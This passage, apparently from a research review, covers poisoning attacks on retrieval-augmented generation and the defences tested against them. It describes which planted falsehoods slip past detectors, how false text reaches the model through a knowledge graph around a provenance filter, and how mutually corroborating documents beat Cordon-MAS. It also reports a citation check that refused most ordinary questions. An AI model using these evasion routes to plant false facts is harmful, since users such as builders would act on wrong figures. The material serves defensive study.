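A system can also ask a language model to look for planted text instead of resolving conflicts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that such a detector flagged 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of planted declarative falsehoods. In the test on falsehoods, it also wrongly flagged 20% of honest texts, twice the rate for false ones. The detector came from research on hidden commands, and a false statement contains no command for it to find. The wrong answers weren't chosen to be close to the correct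 ones, so the detector's failure didn't depend on the errors being small.

Results for prior-agreement checks varied more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, report that false documents that avoided contradicting known facts succeeded against Astute RAG on 51–72% of questions with DeepSeek-V3.2 and on 8–23% with GPT-5.2. The ranges cover three sets of 100 questions, with one false document planted per question. A false document also counted as successful if the reply treated the true and false answers as equally plausible.

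#### What the gap between models implies

With ordinary RAG, GPT-5.2 gave the false answer on 59–84% of questions, not far below DeepSeek-V3.2's 76–98%. Most of the gap between the models appeared only with Astute RAG, which made them write down information from memory and compare it with the documents. GPT-5.2 evidently had information that could counter the false documents, but it didn't use that information reliably without the extra steps.

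An operator would not see this difference by comparing the models' accuracy with no false documents planted. Using Astute RAG, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 80–96% of questions correctly in that condition and GPT-5.2 answered 78–94%. Among three other models, the rate of false answers doesn't neatly follow capability either. With Astute RAG, Llama 3.3 70B gave the false answer on 69–77% of questions, Gemini 3 Flash on 16–32% and Qwen3.5-Plus on 10–26%.

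A test of a defence with one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another, so an operator who changes models should repeat the test. The choice of defence matters just as much. With FaithfulRAG, which also uses the model's knowledge to check documents, GPT-5.2 gave the false answer on 63–87% of questions, about as often as with no defence.

GPT-5.2's low rate could also have a drawback that the experiment didn't measure, because a model can resist false news by distrusting all news. The clean questions don't reveal this, since most have well-established answers. Testing for it would require including real recent changes and measuring how often the model accepted them.

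#### Why an update differs from a slightly wrong value

A false update and a near-prior falsehood are both hard to detect, but for different reasons. A false update claims that something has changed since the model's training. For example, a false report that a museum closed last spring doesn't contradict the model's belief that it opened in 1874. A near-prior falsehood, such as an opening date of 1876, does contradict that belief, but only slightly.

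The two also call for different checks. A system needs a recent, independent record of the event to verify the closure, and an exact, trustworthy copy of an old fact to verify the opening year. A model could become very cautious about claimed events and still overlook a changed digit, or the reverse. GPT-5.2's 8–23% therefore isn't an estimate of how often it would accept a slightly wrong dose or date.

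### Later tests of debate

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested MADAM-RAG. With GPT-5.2, it gave the false answer on only 9–21% of questions. But even when no false documents were planted, it answered 34–41% correctly, compared with 77–88% for ordinary RAG. Much of its low false-answer rate came from giving neither the correct answer nor the false one.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG and three other designs on 921 questions. With no false documents planted, all four answered about 92% correctly, so debate does not inevitably lower accuracy on clean questions. The low clean accuracy with GPT-5.2 may come from the model or from details of the implementation. With one false document, ordinary RAG gave the planted answer on 81.9% of questions. The best design, Recursive Language Models, did so on 24.4%, and MADAM-RAG fell somewhere between.

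MADAM-RAG also appeared to detect contradictions more often than the other designs in Korn's test. However, when the language model that graded the replies marked a contradiction as detected, it was right only about 48.5% of the time, so roughly half of the apparent detections may not have been real.

Regular phrasing in a dataset can inflate a system's score. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts RAMDocs to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. Its system extracts an answer from each document, groups matching answers by fixed rules and then combines them. It beat single calls to a language model on the original benchmark, but a program that used only hand-written rules achieved a perfect score. When the researchers rewrote the documents to remove the regular phrasing, the system did worse than the single calls, and its weak point was extracting the answers. A real page with one altered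 date also lacks regular phrasing, and a system that misreads the date cannot usefully compare it with the dates in other documents.

#### Counting the errors that a defence adds

A defence can also cause failures. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared replies to the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's target answer in unexpected cases.

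An overall attack success rate doesn't show whether a defence has introduced new errors. Suppose ordinary RAG gives the planted answer on 60 of 100 questions. One defence prevents 30 of these errors but introduces 5 new ones, while another prevents 25 and introduces none. Both end with a 35% attack success rate, but the first makes the system fail on 5 questions it previously handled well.

Dahal and Xiong also distinguish replies that mention the planted answer from replies that endorse it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks first. The choice matters especially for conflict-resolving systems, because they often report both sides of a disagreement. Such a reply is a successful attack under Wang, Zhu and colleagues' main measure and a wrong answer under the strict RAMDocs score. A user who learns that two sources disagree about a dose may be better off than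 either score suggests.

### Claims about small edits that remain untested

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that researchers have validated existing defences almost exclusively against statistically anomalous text, leaving systems largely undefended against fluent, coherent falsehoods. The false documents in RAMDocs and several later tests are fluent. But none of the tests of conflict-resolving systems described here varied how far a false value was from the true one.

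It is therefore still a hypothesis that Astute RAG or MADAM-RAG accepts small errors more readily than large ones. *ClashEval* and Sun and colleagues' experiments make it likely, but they tested models without these systems. Writing down a remembered date before reading a document might help a model notice a two-year difference, or it might equally lead the model to treat the two dates as consistent and merge them.

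GPT-5.2's advantage over DeepSeek-V3.2 is also untested for small errors. It could shrink if neither model has memorized the exact values, or grow if GPT-5.2 has memorized more of them.

The tests also don't cover edits that replace the true version. RAMDocs comes closest, because its false documents are real pages with one answer swapped, but it adds them alongside true documents. Patil notes that published attacks in general mostly insert new documents and leave existing values unchanged. If an insider changes the only page that gives a figure, none of MADAM-RAG's agents will have a document that supports the original. Astute RAG can detect the conflict only if the model's internal knowledge includes the original figure.

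## Checking origin, version and independent evidence

Even when only one page in a collection gives a figure, an operator can check where the page came from, whether anyone has altered it since approval, and whether a separate source confirms the figure. These checks don't depend on how believable the figure is, so they can catch a two-year error as easily as a two-hundred-year one. They can still miss an error in an authentic document.

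### What each safeguard needs

With controlled admission, the operator adds only approved documents to the collection and lists them in a manifest. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) recommends that organisations log every addition and restrict who can add documents. Controlled admission works for a company's manuals or a set of regulations, but nobody can approve every page that a web search might return. It also doesn't protect against a careless or dishonest approver.

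A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's exact contents. Changing a single digit gives a completely different hash. The operator records the hash when approving the file and compares it again before use. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the passage's embedding hardly moved, but comparing hashes would have exposed the edit. The recorded hash has to be stored where the attacker can't reach it, or the attacker can replace both the file and the hash. The check covers only the file itself, so it doesn't detect changes to chunks or cached copies made from the file.

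A digital signature also identifies the issuer, who signs the contents with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly those contents. This protection fails if an attacker steals the private key or, like the insider in Patil's study, already has the authority to sign.

Hashes flag honest corrections as well as malicious edits, so someone still has to judge each change. Version comparison makes this easier by listing the differences between a new file and the last approved one. If the only difference on a museum's page is that 1874 has become 1876, a reviewer can ask the museum about that year. Version comparison can't find an error that was already in the approved version. For regulations, reviewers also need the date each version takes effect, because a new edition may be published months before it applies.

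#### When a trusted source is wrong

Operators can also rate sources by reliability. Yingyan He cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which credibility labels on documents cut an attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. The remaining attacks succeeded because the model could still read the labelled text and treat it as true. A rating also covers a whole source, so an altered page keeps the source's rating. In the earlier example about Alan Turing's death, MIRAGE gave Wikipedia a high trust value, which favoured the altered Wikipedia sentence.

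A reliable publisher can also make a mistake with no attacker involved. Its page will then have the right issuer, a valid signature and a matching hash, and a version comparison will show no suspicious change. *ClashEval*'s data would have passed a hash check despite containing an impossible speed-skating time, because nobody had tampered with the data.

Finding such an error takes evidence from outside the source, and that evidence has to be independent. Suppose a share *e* of pages give a wrong figure, the second page copied its figure from the first with probability *c*, and two independent errors match with probability *m*. Both pages then give the same wrong figure with probability

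$$P = e\,[\,c + (1 - c)\,e\,m\,]$$

In an invented example where *e* is 2% and *m* is 10%, two independent pages share a wrong figure about once in 25,000 cases. If there is a 30% chance that the second page copied the first, this rises to about once in 166. Agreement between two pages is therefore weak evidence unless the operator knows where each page got its figure. For some facts, such as a limit set by a regulation, there may be only one original source, with every other page a copy.

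### The building-regulations experiment

In a master's thesis dated November 2026, Yingyan He tested several of these safeguards on a single system. The author registered the hypotheses, tests and thresholds before the first attack, which prevents a researcher from choosing favourable criteria after seeing the results. A second set of experiments in November followed written plans but was not part of the registered tests.

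The system, LightRAG, retrieves chunks of text and uses a knowledge graph. To build the graph, a language model reads each chunk, extracts entities and the relations between them, and writes short descriptions of both. The collection contained two official documents: a merged edition of the UK government's Approved Documents and a manual to the building regulations. A DeepSeek model wrote the answers.

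The author wrote 150 questions, 93 of which concerned life safety, such as the width of escape stairs. For 127 of the questions, the author planted a value that loosened the requirement in one version and a value that tightened it in another. Both kinds of value succeeded 18.1% of the time. The thesis does not compare changes by size.

An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the planted value, contained none of the required correct values and wasn't a refusal. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions in at least two of three runs. The correct values were missing from about 60% of answers, so the attack often removed them without inserting the planted value.

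One planted passage per question was enough to be retrieved and cited in every answer to a targeted question. Planting five instead of one raised the planted share of citations from about 22% to 42%. The attack's success rate rose from 16.0% to 21.8% on one half of the questions and from 10.7% to 26.7% on the other.

A second attack targeted the knowledge graph with false claims about where a rule applies, and it succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions. The author tested the defences against this attack, on 72 targeted and 78 untargeted questions, so the results don't show how well the defences would have stopped the first one.

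#### The three defences

The provenance filter ranks chunks partly by a trust score:

$$S_{\text{trust}} = w_1 S_{\text{source}} + w_2 S_{\text{hash}} - w_3 S_{\text{new}}$$

The first term raises a chunk's score if its file is on the manifest, the second raises it if the hash matches, and the third lowers it if the program can't trace the chunk to the manifest. Official chunks scored 2 and planted ones scored −1, which kept the planted chunks out of the model's context.

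The graph check compares numbers in the knowledge graph with a table of 145 values and limits taken from the official text and removes relations that contradict the table. The citation check uses an NLI model, like the one described earlier. If the cited evidence doesn't support a sentence, the system withholds its answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

The table shows five of the eight combinations. It counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

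| Defence | Attack success rate | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Untargeted questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

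The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half the questions, and the attack used false claims about a rule's scope, which a table of values can't contradict. Planted chunks still reached the model.

### Refusal as a hidden cost

In the experiment, only two setups reduced the attack success rate to zero, one combining the provenance filter with the citation check and the other using all three defences. But with all three, the system refused about 80% of targeted questions and answered only 16.7% correctly, far fewer than with no defence.

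The four combinations that included the citation check refused between 69% and 80% of targeted questions. Their clean accuracy, measured on the untargeted questions, fell by 58 to 74 points. A user with an ordinary question about stairs would usually have been advised to look up the answer.

In the registered runs, every refusal followed a neutral verdict, meaning that the NLI model could neither confirm nor reject the sentence. The check never returned a verdict of contradiction, so the refusals weren't a sign that it had recognised falsehoods. LightRAG's citations name the file but not the passage, so the program compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks, which probably caused the neutral verdicts. The experiment therefore shows how badly this implementation worked, but gives little information about a citation check that compares each sentence with the right passage.

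Accuracy among answered questions doesn't show the problem either. On targeted questions, 85.6% of the model's answers were correct with the provenance filter alone, and 84.0% with both the filter and the citation check. But the model answered every targeted question with the filter alone, and fewer than a quarter of them with both.

Testing the defences one at a time would also have been misleading. The provenance filter raised the share of targeted questions answered correctly by 43.5 percentage points on its own, but by only 14.8 points when the citation check was already on. The filter removed the planted chunks, but the citation check then withheld many of the resulting correct answers.

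### What the provenance filter missed

The provenance filter performed best by far, and the configuration used caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy. In a separate test on a collection without planted text, accuracy didn't change, though the uncertainty allowed for a loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the registered limit of 5. A variant with a different penalty for chunks found by only one of the system's retrieval methods lost 32 points.

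The lack of any loss was to be expected, because every document in the clean collection was on the manifest and received the same trust score, so the score couldn't change their order. The filter also never checked whether a document was true. It excluded the planted documents because they weren't on the manifest, and it would also exclude a genuine new amendment that was not yet on it.

Yingyan He tested this in November with a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it.

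| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 of 20 |
| In the collection but not on the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the collection and on the manifest | 16 of 20 |

The filter seemed to do no harm even when the amendment was missing from the manifest, but only because the amendment's content bypassed the filter through the knowledge graph. LightRAG writes descriptions of entities and relations when it indexes the documents, and it can merge information from several documents into one description. It doesn't record in the descriptions which document each claim came from. When someone asks a question, LightRAG puts the descriptions in the prompt next to the retrieved chunks, and the filter examines only the chunks.

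The author inspected the prompts for the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording. That wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of them and never in the chunks. If the filter had covered the descriptions too, the score would presumably have fallen towards 3 out of 20.

Planted text also reached the model by this route. With the provenance filter on, the graph attack still succeeded in 5 of 216 runs, although none of those answers cited a planted chunk. In a later set of runs, the author checked the full prompts for two questions where this had happened and found the false claim in the graph descriptions every time.

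To close this gap, the operator must approve documents before the system indexes them. The filter would then block planted text, but it would also block a genuine amendment until someone added it to the manifest. Until then, the system would give outdated answers from documents with valid hashes. The operator could reduce the delay by automatically accepting amendments that carry the issuer's signature.

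#### False amendments and confident wording

The thesis also tested three invented amendment notices without any defence. One changed the minimum width of an escape stair from 800 to 900 mm, another reduced the required height of a guard rail at a roof edge from 1,100 to 1,000 mm, and the third reduced a maximum travel distance from 4.5 to 3.5 metres. The false values were fairly close to the true ones, differing by 9% to 22%. The author ran each case six times, three of them on a larger collection that also contained genuine amendments. All 18 answers presented the false value as current.

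The main scoring rule counted none of these answers as a successful attack, because they mentioned the true value. But they described it as the old requirement and the planted value as the new one. The scoring program marked 10 of the 18 answers correct, although a builder who followed them would have used the wrong figure. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a system can mislead users even when it has retrieved the true value.

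The system also confused versions when nobody had planted anything. The author put 12 questions to collections of official documents, 18 days before some 2026 amendments took effect. Five of the questions tested whether the system would present a future rule as current, and it did so on one of them in both collections that contained the amendments. In the larger collection, its answer cited the amendment but left out its effective date. The system also failed both questions that tested whether it could name the document that governs a value, one of which was the same question about the future rule. The sample is small, but the errors suggest that besides storing the right version, the system has to pass the dates to the model, and the model has to include them in its answer.

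Users couldn't rely on an answer's tone to spot errors. Without defences, accuracy fell by 21.6 points, from 89.6% with a clean collection to 68.0% with a poisoned one. The share of answers that used strong wording such as "must" or "shall", without hedging or mentioning conflicting sources, fell by only 4.3 points.

Asking the model how confident it was didn't help either. On the 75 questions targeted with false text, the model gave 134 answers the highest confidence rating, but only 11.9% of them were fully correct. Across all 150 questions in a clean collection, 91.4% of the answers with that rating were correct.

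### Three ways to limit a document's influence

When an operator can't approve every document, a system can try to limit how much any one document affects the answer. ReliabilityRAG looks for agreement among documents and favours those the search engine ranks highly. The RAGuard defence, which is unrelated to the dataset of Reddit posts with the same name, measures how much the answer depends on each passage. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) prevents the model that writes the answer from reading the retrieved documents.

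The table shows one main result for each. The tests used different attacks and measures, so the figures don't show which defence is best.

| System and test | Without the defence | With the defence | With nothing planted | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG, one of ten documents replaced by a hidden command | 31.2% correct | 59.6% correct | 66.0% correct, compared with 66.6% without the defence | Up to 11 model calls |
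| RAGuard, 10% of the data poisoned | 10.1% attack success | 0% attack success | Not reported | 6 model calls |
| Cordon-MAS, five sets of questions | 27.5% attack success | 2.1% attack success | About 49% correct, compared with 53% without the defence | 3 to 4 model calls |

#### ReliabilityRAG

ReliabilityRAG, described earlier, answers from the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents, on the theory that attackers struggle to get their documents to the top of search results.

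*ReliabilityRAG* includes a proof that this rule resists attack if the attacker controls no more than a fifth of the retrieved documents and the NLI model rarely makes mistakes. Under these conditions, the chance of choosing a planted document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. The proof also assumes that answers from planted documents contradict those from honest ones, which is false if only the altered page mentions the fact.

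The preference for high-ranked documents can also favour an edited page, because the page keeps its search ranking after the edit. If the top result gives 1876 for the museum's opening and the second gives 1874, each forms a group of one, so the rule keeps the higher-ranked answer, 1876.

The test in the table used GPT-4o-mini and put the hidden command in the top-ranked document. When the command was in the tenth document instead, accuracy with ReliabilityRAG was 65.4%, almost as high as with no attack. The system needs more computation as the number of documents grows, because it generates an answer from each document and compares every pair of answers, which means 45 comparisons for ten documents. For larger searches, it samples small groups of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones. The main experiments used hidden commands and didn't vary the size of factual errors. Similar trends were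 reported for corpus poisoning.

#### RAGuard

RAGuard first trains the retriever to rank false passages lower. Its second stage generates an answer from all five retrieved passages, then generates five more answers, leaving out a different passage each time. Passage *i* receives the score

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + 0.5\,\max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the similarity between the original answer and the answer without the passage, and *ΔHᵢ* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. RAGuard discards the passage with the highest score.

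The perfect result in the table covers only 69 questions for which the system had retrieved a planted document, and the attack had worked on just seven of them without a defence. Zero successes in 69 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. RAGuard also prevented every attack on 190 questions when 30% of the data was poisoned. However, the researchers measured retrieval quality and attack success, and didn't report how often the final answers were correct or how often the system refused.

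The test passages somewhat resembled small edits, since some were genuine passages with a false statement added and others had key facts reversed. But the results aren't broken down by these types or by the size of the error. *RAGuard* acknowledges that a date off by one year may go undetected, because the answers with and without the false passage would be too similar.

Suppose removing the altered museum page changes the answer from "The museum opened in 1876" to "The museum opened in 1874". The similarity might be 0.98, so the page scores only 0.02 if the model's uncertainty doesn't change. Removing a harmless page might change the wording enough to give a similarity of 0.95 and a score of 0.05. RAGuard would then discard the harmless page. (These similarities are invented.)

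When only one page contains the answer, removing that page changes the answer completely, so the method gives the page a high score whether it is true or false. Several planted passages that support each other can escape detection, since removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers describe a version that removes passages one after another but report no results for it.

#### Cordon-MAS

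Cordon-MAS divides the work among four components. The Extractor reduces the documents to short factual claims. The Auditor looks for support from other documents and rejects risky claims. The Gate classifies the remaining claims as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. The Synthesizer writes an answer using only the approved claims.

This division addresses a weakness that Yu and colleagues found in simpler defences. When they told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text, attack success fell only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes noted a contradiction in its reasoning but still endorsed the false claim. Separating the components removes persuasive wording before the final step, but it doesn't correct a wrong date that the Extractor turns into a short claim.

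The Auditor calculates the risk of a claim as

$$R = I\,(1 - S)$$

where *I* measures how much the answer changes without the claim and *S* is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. If a claim has no outside support, its risk equals its influence. A true claim that appears on only one page can therefore fail the audit because the answer depends on it. A two-year error may pass, since changing 1874 to 1876 barely alters the text of the answer. The Gate could still notice the two conflicting years if both claims reached it. These predictions follow from the formula, because the main experiments didn't vary the size of factual errors.

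Cordon-MAS refused 40% of questions when nothing had been planted. Of every 100 such questions, it answered about 49 correctly and 11 incorrectly, while ordinary RAG answered about 53 correctly and 47 incorrectly. Cordon-MAS therefore gave about 36 fewer wrong answers and only four fewer correct ones, a much better tradeoff than that of the citation check in the building-regulations experiment. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on what users do after a refusal. Cordon-MAS also took 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and cost 2.8 times as much.

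The low attack success rate may not hold for other questions. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it was 2.0% with one sample of questions and 26.5% with another. In a SciFact test where five planted documents presented the false claim as a correction of earlier research, much like the invented amendment notices, the rate also reached 26%, even though Yu and colleagues had added a check against the model's own knowledge for that test.

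The most effective attack used documents written to corroborate one another, and 63.3% of these attempts passed every stage. Yu and colleagues conclude that the system would need evidence from outside the retrieved documents, such as provenance records, signatures or a verified database. Adding these would bring back the problems of keeping a manifest up to date and handling an official source that is wrong.
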